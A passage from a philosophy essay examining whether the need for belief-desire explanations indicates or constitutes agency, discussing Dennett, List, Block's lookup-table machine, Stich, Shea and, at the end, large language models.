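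*Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) contains an example that illustrates this, perhaps better than intended. Gładziejewski considers the string 0110111001101110 and scores a rule by its length plus the number of digits it gets wrong, ignoring the length of the instruction to repeat. Repeating "01" eight times scores 2 + 10 = 12 bits, repeating "01101111" twice scores 8 + 2 = 10, and copying out the whole string scores 16. He picks the 10-bit rule as the best of the three. But the string is exactly "01101110" printed twice, so a fourth rule scores only 8 bits and fits the string without error, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

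Gładziejewski also points out that the shortest description is not always the best one to use. People have to balance how much detail they lose, how accurately they predict and how much effort the calculation takes. Someone who could remember only two digits would make at least six errors, the number they would get by repeating "10" eight times. The person's limits affect which rule they use, but not how well the rule fits.

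This answers the most obvious worry about the constitutive reading. The fire destroyed the engineer's notes but did not change the regularities in the machine's routes. If having the right regularities is enough for agency, the fire did not change whether the machine was an agent.

Dennett also describes a way to look for such regularities that does not depend on what anyone needs. If a restaurant puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window, we can compare the crowds it draws in New York and Tokyo, then change its colour, lettering or meaning. Changes in the meaning that passers-by can read predict changes in crowd size better than changes in lettering do. An experimenter who varies one feature at a time can therefore find out that the sign works by producing a belief.

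But the defence changes the test from whether anyone needs the agent-level explanation to whether a certain pattern exists. It also requires Dennett to say what sort of thing a belief is, if it is a pattern and not a part of the brain.

### Centres of gravity and lost socks

Dennett's answer is that beliefs are abstract objects, rather like centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point and not a part of an object. For weights m₁ and m₂ at positions x₁ and x₂ on a very light bar, it lies at

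x = (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

Something can be a fact about a system even if an explainer can do without it. A light bar 4 metres long, with 1 kg at one end and 3 kg at the other, balances at its centre of mass, 3 metres from the lighter weight. Nobody would find the centre of mass by taking the bar apart, and someone who could calculate the motion of every particle would not need it, but the bar would still balance there.

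The philosophers Peter Smith and Fred Dretske objected to Dennett's comparison for opposite reasons. Smith thought that centres of gravity are useful fictions. He said that describing the gravitational attraction between the Earth and the Moon as involving two points is a good approximation, but strictly false. Dretske said he was a realist about centres of gravity. He said that the Earth pulls on every part of the Moon, and that the sum of those forces acts through a point.

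Dennett replies with the example of his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he has ever lost. This point is defined as exactly as a centre of gravity and does not depend on an observer, but it is useless. If abstract objects exist, both points exist. Dennett thinks the more interesting sense of "real" is the one in which scientists take centres of gravity seriously and ignore his lost sock center. In that sense, centres of gravity are real because they are good abstract objects, which help us represent real forces clearly.

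A critic can object that this still depends on the explainer, since "good" means good for someone. But while explainers decide which points are worth naming, how bodies behave determines which points are useful for prediction. A parked lorry tips over when its centre of gravity is no longer above the area between its wheels, whether or not anyone is watching. Its position relative to the centre of Dennett's lost socks has no such effect.

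The comparison is also weaker because the formula picks out exactly one point for each set of weights, whereas nobody has a formula that derives a unique set of beliefs from a person's behaviour. Dennett doesn't think there has to be a single right answer.

### When two good accounts conflict

Davidson also accepted that different interpretations could fit the same person equally well, but he thought this was harmless. He compared them to temperature scales. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius, and the different numbers don't show that temperature is unreal. The formula F = 1.8C + 32 converts readings between the scales, so equivalent readings give the same information about how hot something is.

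Dennett thinks interpretations can disagree in a way that temperature scales can't. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a good account of what Ella believes and wants. They agree about most of what she will do, but Brown's account predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones's does not. No formula converts one account into the other.

Dennett denies that Brown's account would be proved right if his prediction came true. Brown and his rival both expected to make some mistakes, and Brown may have been wrong on other occasions, such as when predicting whether Ella would order steak or lobster. Over the years, each account may succeed in some cases where the other fails, and nothing in the record would let either man improve his account. Someone who looked closely enough at the details might have foreseen what Ella would do, but only by abandoning the intentional stance for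 the design stance or the physical stance.

Dennett concludes that two patterns could be equally real, with no deeper fact about which one describes Ella's real beliefs. The choice between them would be up to the observer. But he thinks some accounts are simply wrong, such as one which insists that a woman didn't believe a gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and which then has to invent a reason for that fantasy too.

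This concedes a lot to the critic. Ella is an agent on both accounts, but the observer partly decides what she believes and wants. Most people would say there was a fact about whether Ella intended to kill herself before anyone interpreted her. Dennett can say that the risk was real, since the physical facts might have revealed it. He only has to deny that there was always a further fact about her intention.

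On the indicative reading, we don't have to draw that conclusion from a tie. Brown's and Jones's accounts are evidence about Ella's internal states. One of them may describe those states correctly even though both predict her equally well, just as two maps may be equally good for getting home when only one has the side streets right. Perhaps neither account matches her states exactly, but we would have to discover that about Ella and could not infer it from the tie alone.

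### What explicability is a sign of

List worries that Dennett's approach leaves agency "largely in the eye of the beholder". He treats the need for the intentional stance as "indicative" of agency, "not constitutive of it". He can say what this need indicates because his functional definition of an agent refers to states that work as beliefs and desires, but not to anyone explaining the system's behavior.

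The critic can now ask what the test contributes. If being an agent means having such states, we might look for the states and ignore explanations. But List's definition specifies only what has to be true of the delivery machine for it to want to avoid traffic, not how to find out whether it is true. Comparing explanations is one way to find out.

List's two comparisons, with a driving licence and with gravity, give the test different roles as evidence. A driving licence is evidence of an ability that we can also check by watching the holder drive. We know about gravity only through its effects and how well it explains what we observe. If agency is like gravity, explanation is the main evidence we will ever have for it, whereas if agency were like the ability to drive, the test would be a convenience that we could replace with something better.

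Beliefs are probably somewhere in between. We can't observe them directly, but we have evidence for them besides the success of an explanation. An investigator can give the delivery machine a false traffic report and see whether it sends the vans the wrong way, or search its inner workings for a state that changes with the report.

The comparison with gravity also shows how successful explanations can mislead. Newton treated gravity as a force between bodies, whereas Einstein explained it by the curvature of spacetime. Yet, as Dennett notes, scientists and engineers still use Newton's mechanics for most everyday calculations. The success of Newton's theory was good evidence that something systematic makes apples fall and planets orbit, but weaker evidence of what that something is. Likewise, a good agent-level explanation may show that a person has internal states that guide behaviour without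 showing that those states are much like beliefs as we ordinarily think of them.

List's definition also takes representation for granted. A metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms up. We could say that the bend represents the temperature or merely that the temperature causes it. If the bend represents the temperature only because someone finds it useful to say so, then the definition depends on explainers after all, and List has returned to the constitutive reading. He needs an account on which a state represents something because of how it works in the system. For example, a state of the delivery machine might represent a traffic jam if it normally arises when there is a jam and changes the route in a way that would be appropriate if there were one. That condition does not mention observers, but "appropriate" assumes that the machine has a goal, so the goal needs the same kind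 of account.

### When the evidence misleads

The need to mention a system's goals when explaining it is an unreliable sign of whether it has them. Engineers might understand a simple animal so well that they never need to mention its goals, even though it has some. The company's staff needed to talk about the delivery machine's goals only because they had lost the notes, so their need doesn't show that the machine had any.

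Probability gives a way to say when the need is good evidence. What matters is how much more often explainers would need the agent-level explanation for an agent than for something else:

P(need | agent) / P(need | not an agent).

Suppose that experienced engineers would need such an explanation for 90% of the agents they met and 10% of the other systems. They would be 9 times as likely to need one for an agent as for another system, so if a system had a 50% chance of being an agent beforehand, their need would raise the probability to 90%. Suppose that people who know nothing about machines would need one for 95% of agents and 80% of other systems. They would be only about 1.2 times as likely to need one for an agent, so their need would raise the probability from 50% to 54%.

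So explanatory need can be evidence even though it depends on the explainer. A thermometer's reading depends on how the thermometer works, but we can still learn the temperature from it if we know how far to trust the instrument. But losing the notes would have created the same need whether or not the delivery machine was an agent. The new need therefore gives us no reason to change our minds about the machine, and we should still rely on what the engineer knew before the fire.

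Nobody has measured these percentages. Doing so would be hard because we would need a set of systems already sorted into agents and non-agents by some other test, and there is no agreed test of that kind.

Investigators can still look for signs that the need for an agent-level explanation comes mainly from the people explaining the system. They can give these people better tools and more information about the mechanism. If the need then quickly disappears, it was weak evidence of agency. If well-informed explainers who work in different ways still need the agent-level explanation, it is harder to attribute the need to ignorance. Investigators can also change only what the system could know and check whether the agent-level explanation correctly predicts the result. A merely convenient story would probably fail this test. None of this proves that the system is an agent, because an unknown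 mechanism without beliefs might produce the same results.

### Indeterminate content

Even if an agent has the right kind of internal states, they may not have definite contents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this concern to Quine, who argued that there is never a single correct way to work out what other people mean and believe. In his best-known example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "rabbit part" or "stage of a rabbit", and nothing about the utterance settles which.

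In *Choice Paralysis*, MacBride (2023) uses this problem against List. List studies agents from the third-person perspective and leaves out what it is like to be one. MacBride argues that the contents of an agent's thoughts are indeterminate from that perspective, and that an agent whose thoughts had no determinate content could not choose.

MacBride illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student, whom MacBride calls Pierre. Pierre has to decide whether to join the Free French forces in England and avenge his brother or stay with his grieving mother. He thinks, "I love my mother". According to MacBride, what it is like to love her makes the meaning of this thought definite for him. Without that experience, Pierre could not tell which course fits his beliefs and desires, and he might remain permanently in "choice paralysis". MacBride concludes that free will requires conscious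 experience, which List leaves out of his definition.

This argument makes the same kind of mistake that the main objection attributes to the test. List's third-person perspective is the investigator's, so it doesn't follow that Pierre knows his own thoughts only as an investigator would, or that his thoughts are vague because an observer finds them hard to pin down. Someone who holds the constitutive reading might have to accept that inference, but List does not.

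Many ambiguities also disappear when we look beyond a single sentence. MacBride imagines someone who says, "I want to make a replica of Thoreau's desk at Walden Pond." A friend takes this to mean that the speaker wants to travel to Walden Pond to build the desk. The words allow both readings, but the two plans lead to different actions, so an observer could tell them apart by seeing whether the speaker packs a suitcase. Quine's alternatives are much harder to tell apart, because there is never a rabbit without rabbit parts. But if two readings of a thought support the same action in every situation, so that no observation of behaviour could distinguish them, an agent can act without settling which is correct.

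MacBride might still be right that experience contributes something to the content of Pierre's thoughts, as some philosophers hold. If so, List's functional definition is incomplete as an account of human belief, and List's idea of agency is too thin for MacBride's purposes. But this would not show that agency depends on the explainer.

### Histories that branch at one level

Sceptics about free will make the parallel complaint that an agent's options seem open only because we don't know the agent's exact micro-state. List's answer uses a toy model, in which a system moves through six moments in time, and up to three different micro-states can realise each macro-state. A smaller version has three moments and three possible histories:

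| History | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | b₁ | d₁ |
| 2 | a₂ | b₂ | e₁ |
| 3 | a₃ | c₁ | e₂ |

Each entry is a micro-state, and its letter shows which macro-state it realises, so a₁, a₂ and a₃ are three ways of being in macro-state A. Each micro-state has only one possible successor, so the system is deterministic at the micro-level. But at the macro-level the histories branch, because A can lead to B or C, and B can lead to D or E. If A is a taxi driver waiting at a junction, B and C could be the two roads he might take.

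List gives three reasons to regard the openness at the macro-level as real. First, determinism is defined relative to a level, so learning about the micro-states cannot make the macro-states fix what happens next. Second, good scientific practice supports treating the properties at each level as real if explanations need them and nothing more fundamental rules them out. Third, there may be no lowest level. List and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, alternating between determinism and indeterminism, is coherent. In such a world, it would make no sense to ask whether events were determined without specifying a level.

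The point about definitions is correct but proves little, because the model also fits a face-down pack of cards. The pack looks the same from above whatever order the cards are in, so its visible state leaves open which card comes next. Yet most people would say that the next card is already fixed and the players just don't know which it is. The branching in the model is therefore compatible with the outcome being fixed but unknown. List thinks the taxi driver is different because what he does next is open as a matter of having options, not of chance. He may be right, but that distinction comes from our theories of agency and not from the branching diagram, which List offers only as a "proof of concept".

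The appeal to scientific practice does not answer this critic, who doubts that what explanations require is a guide to what is real. The argument from an endless series of levels is a better reply to anyone who thinks the most detailed description always takes precedence, but nobody knows whether the world has such a series.

Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, accepts that higher levels may be real but still finds List's reply inadequate, because the world also contains the lower-level facts and behaves in accordance with them. If the driver's micro-state is a₃, he will take road C, and anyone who adds the micro-state to the agent-level description will know that he will.

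Kokko raises a second problem. Suppose the agent-level description includes all the driver's reasons, and they favour road B. If road C remains open to him, he may take it despite those reasons, which looks more like a loss of control than like freedom. List and Wlodek Rabinowicz reply that several options can be open when the agent endorses only one. Kokko thinks this does not help if the process leading from endorsement to action is indeterministic. He suggests that an agent's reasons may determine the choice, and that the openness belongs to a different part of the psychological level.

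Other critics target List's claim that the levels are compatible. List has said that someone could refute his account by showing that physical determinism makes it impossible for an agent to do otherwise. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, offers a simple probabilistic model intended to show this. The branching table shows that determinism at one level does not by itself imply determinism at another, so Gebharter needs additional assumptions, and he claims that List is committed to them. Incompatibilism is the view that free will and determinism cannot both be true, and Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, argues that List's account does not refute its most plausible version.

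### What complete knowledge would take away

These criticisms apply much more to the driver's options than to his beliefs. Suppose an observer learns that the system in the table is in micro-state a₁. She can then work out that it is in macro-state A, just as someone who knew the motion of every molecule in a gas could calculate its temperature, and someone who knew every detail of a driver's brain could in principle work out what he intended. But the observer also knows that B and then D will follow, so C is no longer possible given everything she knows. Complete knowledge therefore confirms the system's macro-state but leaves only one possible future, unless we deliberately set part of that knowledge aside.

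A description can leave out detail and still state a fact, so missing detail is not a good reason to dismiss beliefs and desires as "merely epistemic." The complaint is more serious when the extra detail would change the answer, as it does when we ask which road the driver could take.

This helps the test only if a system can be an intentional agent without having open alternatives. List thinks that agent-level explanations presuppose real options, so for him, losing the argument about the driver's options would also threaten the case for agency. He says it would be a double standard to treat the possibilities in chemistry and biology as real and those in the human sciences as imaginary. Defenders of the test don't have to agree that agent-level explanations presuppose real options. On Kokko's proposal, for example, we can explain the driver's choice by what he believed and wanted even if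 his reasons determined it.

### Which versions of the test survive

The objection succeeds against the view that what makes a system an agent is people's actual need to treat it as one. That view makes agency depend on the manuals, training and computing power people have, and it cannot explain why the fire made no difference to the machine.

The constitutive reading is more defensible if it holds the question fixed and lets the explainer vary. Anyone who wants to know what two taxi rides have in common needs a description that groups them together, however fast they can calculate. People choose which questions to ask, but not what would answer them. Dennett's version, on which agency consists in having the right patterns of behaviour, also meets the objection, although it sometimes leaves it to the observer to decide what an agent believes. This version is no longer a test of indispensability,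 however, because a pattern can be real even if nobody needs it.

The indicative reading survives the objection, because evidence often depends on who gathers it. But the objection does weaken List's suggestion that a system may qualify as an agent if its complexity makes other explanations practically infeasible. What is feasible depends on the explainer, as the company found when it lost its notes. Anyone who counts this kind of need as a sign of agency should first ask whether they would have been just as helpless with an equally complicated system that had no goals.

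## Systems that behave like agents without the right inner workings

Philosophers have imagined several complicated systems that have no goals but behave as an agent would in every situation. An observer who can't see inside one of these systems would explain its behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Critics of the test say that an observer who looked inside would find nothing that counts as a belief or desire.

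### A conversation stored in a table

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers list every string of sentences that two people could type in an hour with one of them always making sense. To keep the machine's replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

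Block's machine replies sensibly to whatever the interrogator types, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Block used the example to attack the view that intelligence, in the sense of thought or reason, is a capacity to give sensible replies. The example also threatens the test for agency, because after an hour the interrogator will say that the machine remembers her remark about the weather and wants to change the subject.

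McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, credits John McCarthy with first mentioning the table-lookup idea in 1956, long before McCarthy ascribed beliefs to thermostats.

### How large the table would be

Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and assumes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 sensible sentences could then go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ different ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

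A smaller version of the machine stores only one reply to each possible series of remarks by the interrogator. If she makes k remarks, it needs 10¹⁵ᵏ replies to the last one, and the earlier replies add almost nothing to the total. For an hour's conversation in which she makes 50 remarks, it still needs 10⁷⁵⁰ replies.

Even a very short conversation takes a lot of space. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, allows five bits for each word and, in one of his estimates, a storage density of a terabit (10¹² bits) per cubic centimetre. With those figures and Block's 10¹⁵ sentences, the table would grow as follows:

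| Remarks by the interrogator | Replies to store | Bits | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ | 100 litres |
| 2 | 10³⁰ | 10³² | A cube 46 km across |
| 3 | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁴⁷ | About 70 times the volume of the Sun |

Shieber's own calculation is based on how long a conversation lasts. At 200 words a minute, speech carries about 16.7 bits a second, so a conversation lasting t seconds can go in about 2^(16.7t) ways. He generously allows one bit of storage for each. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a terabit per cubic centimetre, could hold a conversation for 5.6 seconds, not quite long enough to say a 20-word sentence. Doubling the radius would add less than a fifth of a second. A machine that filled the universe and stored a bit in every Planck volume, an extremely small unit, would last about 37 seconds, or 27 if we allow for the time signals take to cross it.

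Block had already replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The constitutive reading is the same kind of claim about agency, so his example threatens it no matter how large the table would have to be. But if explanatory need is only evidence of agency, we should consider what real systems are like, and Shieber's figures help the test. Since nobody can build the table, several minutes of sensible conversation are good evidence that a machine produces its replies in some other way.

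That other way might still be unimpressive. Block suggests combining a small table with tricks like those in a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychiatrist. The program picked out keywords, so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Shieber's calculation does not rule out the kind of machine Block suggests, although questions designed to expose the tricks might.

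### Whose beliefs explain the replies

A complete copy of the table would not help the interrogator explain the conversation, because the table is far longer than the conversation. The agent-level explanation is shorter, so the machine passes the test if we compare only the lengths of the explanations.

But we can explain the machine's conversation just as briefly without treating the machine as an agent. If it makes a clever pun, that is because one of its programmers thought of the pun and stored it. This explanation still has to cite beliefs and desires, but they are the programmer's. The test therefore has to require that the explanation cite the system's own beliefs and desires. Otherwise a printed novel would pass, because we explain its words by citing the beliefs and desires of its author.

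Block gives another example of borrowed intelligence. A man plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by using each grandmaster's moves against the other. Spectators who explain his moves by his understanding of chess are right that an agent understood the position, but that agent was the grandmaster whose move he copied.

From outside, the interrogator can't easily tell whether the beliefs that explain the replies are the machine's or its programmers', so her agent-level explanation of the machine is only the best one available to her. Someone who can intervene is better able to tell. Block compares the machine with a two-way radio. If the person at the other end of the radio learns that it has started to rain, the replies may change. Telling the machine's programmers about the rain changes nothing, because they settled every reply before the conversation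 began. The agency behind the machine's replies is still theirs, just as the agency behind the radio's replies belongs to the person at the other end.

A defender of the machine could object that it does have beliefs. If the interrogator types that her sister is coming to tea, the machine's later replies reflect this, and they would have been different if she hadn't said it. A huge number of positions in the table follow that remark, and being in one of them seems to make a difference to the replies, much as the monkey's intention made a difference to its reach.

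However, no single state of the machine connects these positions. If a technician changes the stored reply to "Who is coming to tea?" in one position, every other reply stays the same. When a person changes her mind about who is coming, that one change in belief explains why she answers many questions differently, puts out a different number of cups and stops listening for the doorbell. The table's replies about the sister agree with one another only because the programmers made them agree.

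### A table that nobody wrote

McDermott rejects the assumption that people had to think up the replies in the table. If researchers had a program that modelled a human mind, they could use automatic rules to convert it into a table that gave the same replies for an hour of conversation. He thinks we should grant this optimised version whatever mental states we would grant the original. He also thinks critics wrongly focus on the trivial routine that searches the table and neglect the table itself. He concludes only that we can't dismiss the machine's intelligence out of hand.

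This weakens Block's claim that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers, but it doesn't show that the finished table is an agent. The conversion requires working out the original program's reply in every possible conversation. If producing those replies takes thought, the thinking may have happened during the conversion, and the table may only store the results, as a printed table of logarithms does. The technician's experiment also has the same result as before, since changing what the original program believed about the sister would alter many replies, while changing an entry in the table alters only one.

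### A body controlled from elsewhere

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human-looking body with a radio link in place of a brain. The body sends its sensory input to a distant computer, and a program there sends back instructions for every movement. The program works from a vast but finite list of conditionals stating what a typical human with a given history would do in response to given stimulation. The body therefore walks, talks and makes tea exactly as a person would.

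Block argues that a finite list could be enough, because people would behave the same way if their senses passed on only finely rounded values. Only finitely many sequences of stimuli would then be possible in any finite time, and programmers could in principle catalogue them as they did the interrogator's remarks.

A neighbour who watches the body fill the kettle can hardly avoid saying that it wants tea. An engineer who intercepts the radio signals can say instead that it filled the kettle because an instruction arrived. The agent-level explanation of the body alone is therefore dispensable. The distance between the body and the computer is irrelevant, since a person's hand also moves on instructions from elsewhere, and nobody thinks the hand is an agent. The proper candidate is the body together with whatever controls it, and different controllers give different results:

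| What controls the body | What explains its choice of movements | Where the agency lies |
|---|---|---|
| A human operator | What the operator believes and wants now | In the operator |
| A stored list of responses | What the authors of the list believed when they wrote it | In the authors |
| A program with its own working beliefs and goals | The program's current states | In the program and body together |

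Peacocke's program belongs in the second row if people wrote the list. Block also describes a controller that is harder to classify, a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and moves a robot accordingly. He thinks the computer is only calculating trajectories, even when the robot behaves as you do when you do philosophy. His verdict is less convincing here than it was for the lookup table. If someone altered the simulated brain state that corresponds to your belief about who is coming to tea, the robot would answer many questions differently and put out a different number of cups. That state looks like a belief by List's functional definition.

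### Believers who make mistakes

Dennett's account also has trouble with systems that clearly are agents. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, Stephen Stich (2011) argues that the account ties beliefs to an ideal of rationality that people do not meet. An ideally rational system would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradict itself.

An ideally rational system could not make a mistake in reasoning. Stich imagines an astronaut who sends his craft into a dangerous spin by setting the controls wrongly. He might have made a slip when working out the setting by hand because the computer was down, or he might have seen an asteroid through the window but forgotten to allow for its gravity. People give explanations like these all the time, but neither makes sense if the astronaut is ideally rational. Irrational desires raise the same problem,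 as when a man who knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives buys a bar and eats it.

Stich thinks that attributing an ideal reasoner's beliefs to people would also erase distinctions that matter when we blame them. In his example, a safety engineer called Oscar fails to prevent an explosion, although his data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a warning. Oscar has a good defence, because the implication rests on a theorem that a mathematician proved only six months after the accident. An ideal reasoner would have derived the equation anyway, so if we attribute ideal beliefs to Oscar, we can't accept his excuse.

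Dennett replies that the assumption of rationality is deeply rooted in how we interpret people. When a prediction fails, we first suppose that the person lacked information or had other priorities. If someone remains unpredictable, we may switch from the intentional stance to a version of the design stance, as he thinks we sometimes do with the insane. Dennett says that when a person seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there is no coherent description of what they believe, because the best evidence for one belief is also evidence against the other.

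Stich answers with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. Stich supposes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Stich agrees with Dennett about more baffling failures. If a worker knew he had to evacuate the building when a red light flashed, saw it flash, and said only that evacuating had never occurred to him, we would look for a hidden motive. So attributing beliefs to people requires them to have some rationality, but they can still make familiar mistakes.

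Stich also reads Dennett as suggesting that evolution keeps people close to the ideal, because natural selection favours true beliefs. He replies that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to treat every similar food as poisonous, even if most are safe.

Stich is right about the lemonade stand. The explanation of the boy's mistake combines his beliefs about coins, his wish to give the right change and a fact about how he adds. Dennett could assign the fact about adding to the design stance, but the explanation would still need the beliefs and the wish. List can accept this more easily than Dennett, because List's functional definition of belief doesn't require ideal rationality. But adding random errors to an ideal agent, as Orseau and colleagues did in their model, isn't enough. If the boy usually goes wrong when he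 has to carry a digit, his mistakes are evidence of how he calculates.

Dennett deliberately excludes evidence about a system's inner workings from the intentional stance. He describes two robots, Ruth and Sally, designed to act like a woman called Mary. Ruth has internal processes that closely model Mary's. Sally reaches the same results by a different method, and her delays and errors may not match Mary's. Attributing Mary's beliefs and desires to the robots predicts both robots' actions equally well, so there is no difference between them from the intentional stance.

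Stich explains that Dennett's view protects the idea of a responsible person from the threat that brain science will show people lack beliefs. If having beliefs implies nothing definite about a system's inner workings, no discovery about the brain can show this. But then no discovery about a machine's inner workings can show that it lacks beliefs either, even if the machine turns out to be a lookup table.

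### Real representations and coherent goals

Philosophers who find that unacceptable can make inner workings part of the criterion for agency. Hong Yu Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, contrasts this architectural approach with a behavioural one. Someone who takes the behavioural approach is like an anthropologist who meets an unknown people and has only their behaviour to go on. The strongest form of her question is whether their behaviour makes sense only if she attributes agency to them, which is close to the indispensability test. In the architectural approach, which is more like physiology, researchers start with systems they are sure are agents, study how those systems are built, and try to work out what agency requires.

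Which systems count as agents depends heavily on where researchers start. Many philosophers begin with adult humans and require an agent to be able to give reasons for its actions, which excludes most or all other animals. Physiologists look for flexible control by the central nervous system rather than reflexes. Block's approach avoids treating human architecture as the standard. He allows that Martians could think very differently from us and still be intelligent, and he excludes only certain ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up responses in a table.

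Nicholas Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that architectural accounts usually fail to require that a system's goals fit together. Realists identify goals by the internal representations a system uses and how it calculates with them, which doesn't guarantee that the goals cohere. Instrumentalists treat having a goal as displaying a certain pattern of behaviour. They automatically require some coherence among goals, because an observer can't find such a pattern in behaviour that constantly undermines itself.

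The delivery machine could have this problem. Suppose it contains one planner that tries to deliver parcels quickly and another that tries to save fuel, and they take turns every ten minutes. The first sends the vans out and the second calls them back. Each planner represents its goal and calculates well, but the machine as a whole achieves little. We would explain its behaviour better by treating it as two planners than as a single agent.

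The machine would do better if it scored every plan by both goals:

score = a × parcels delivered on time − b × fuel used.

If the weights a and b stay fairly stable, the system will not undo at noon what it did ten minutes earlier. In Shea's human example, someone at a buffet wants to eat a lot but also wants their friends' respect, and has to weigh these goals fairly consistently. He thinks agents characteristically display some coherence of this kind and have mechanisms that produce it. As a system's ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour become more complex, it has more opportunities to undermine itself, so it needs these mechanisms more.

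Shea's requirement is weaker than the ideal Stich criticises, since he says substantial incoherence is normal in human action. It excludes Block's machine, whose replies are coherent only because the programmers kept Aunt Bertha's character consistent. But a committee can satisfy the requirement, because the premise-based procedure keeps the committee's judgements consistent.

The requirement hardly applies to a system with only one goal, such as a chess program whose goal is to win, because it has nothing to trade off. Shea can accept this because he treats coherence mechanisms as one dimension along which systems become more agentive. His proposal is therefore more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether a simple one is an agent.

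### Making the inner workings part of what needs explaining

The explanatory test and the architectural criterion can be combined by requiring the agent-level explanation to cover more than the system's ordinary behaviour. It would also have to explain what happens when someone alters part of the system, what kinds of mistakes the system makes, and why its actions mostly serve the same goals.

For example, engineers might find a component of the delivery machine that changes whenever the machine receives a report that a bridge has closed. They could set that component to its "closed" state themselves. If the machine then sends the vans another way, revises their arrival times and cancels a collection on the far bank, the simplest explanation is that it now believes the bridge is closed. This kind of explanation would fail for Block's table, because altering an entry changes only one reply.

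The comparison of explanations is still needed. The engineers could also describe the component by its voltage, so they have to apply the explanatory test again, to this part of the machine, and show that calling it a representation of the bridge explains more. Ruth and Sally could both pass the wider test with different programs, provided that each had states that worked as beliefs and goals. The wider test would still be neutral about what a system is made of, but no longer about how it produces its behaviour.

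Unlike Dennett's view, the wider test allows discoveries about the brain to count against human agency. If people turned out to work like Block's table, they would fail the test. Block isn't sure what he would conclude about human intelligence in that case, but he thinks common sense and cognitive psychology both provide overwhelming evidence that people don't work this way. Shieber's figures also support this, since a table the size of a human brain, storing a terabit per cubic centimetre, would run out of replies after about three seconds.

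## Applying the test to AI systems

Engineers can read and change every number inside an artificial neural network, whereas nobody can record the state of every neuron in a taxi driver's brain. AI systems are therefore well suited to the wider test, in which the agent-level explanation has to cover what happens when someone alters part of the system. Much like Nozick's Martians, the engineers have a complete lower-level account but still want to know why the system did what it did.

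Most of the dispute concerns large language models. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes such a model as a program that continues a piece of text. Given "Once upon a time", for example, it might add "there was a fierce dragon". Developers train a neural network on a vast body of human writing, which sets the network's internal numbers, called weights. The network then calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A chatbot is a model inside a program that takes turns with a user. A language model agent can also use tools such as internet search.

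### Levels of description and explainable AI

List begins with the complete lower-level account of an AI system. He thinks that anyone who considers only the algorithms will miss what the system can do, and that we may understand it better through its high-level "beliefs" and "goals". As with the two taxi rides, the arithmetic behind one chatbot answer does not show what that answer has in common with others. This is a reason to want some higher-level description, but that description need not mention an agent.

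List comes closer to addressing agency when he discusses the demand for explainable AI. He cites a distinction between interpretability, which lets developers understand how a model works, and explainability, which gives users an understandable reason for a decision. Users usually ask contrastive questions, such as why a car drove through a junction instead of stopping. An agent-level explanation suits these questions because it includes the options the system had and what favoured one of them. List concludes that the demand for explainability may even be a reason to build AI systems with stable belief-like and goal-like states.

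This is a good argument about design, but wanting a certain kind of explanation doesn't make it true. Suppose a bank's system reports that it refused a loan because it believed the applicant's income was too low, when it was responding to her postcode. The report is easy to understand but wrong, as the bank can discover by changing the income and the postcode separately and rerunning the application. The demand for explainability therefore supports the test only if the beliefs and goals in the explanation affect what the system does.

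### Text statistics as a rival

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human-like than they are. Bender and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which puts words together according to patterns in its training data. On this view, a chatbot that says Paris is the capital of France produces a likely sentence but has no belief about Paris.

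In a 2025 paper that List quotes, Levinstein and Herrmann reply that predicting text is compatible with having beliefs. A person who invests money or works out how to get from Prague to Toronto does better with an accurate picture of the world. A model that has to predict text about investments and journeys might also do better with one, even if its developers rewarded it only for good predictions. They call the question of whether models have beliefs "largely an empirical matter".

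A language model's training method doesn't settle whether it passes the test. "The model calculated the most probable words" is true of a language model whatever goes on inside it, just as "neurons fired" is true of any human action. To compete with an agent-level explanation, a statistical explanation has to specify which patterns the model uses. If it cites only superficial patterns in the wording, it predicts, for example, that rewording a question without changing its meaning will often change the answer, which researchers can check.

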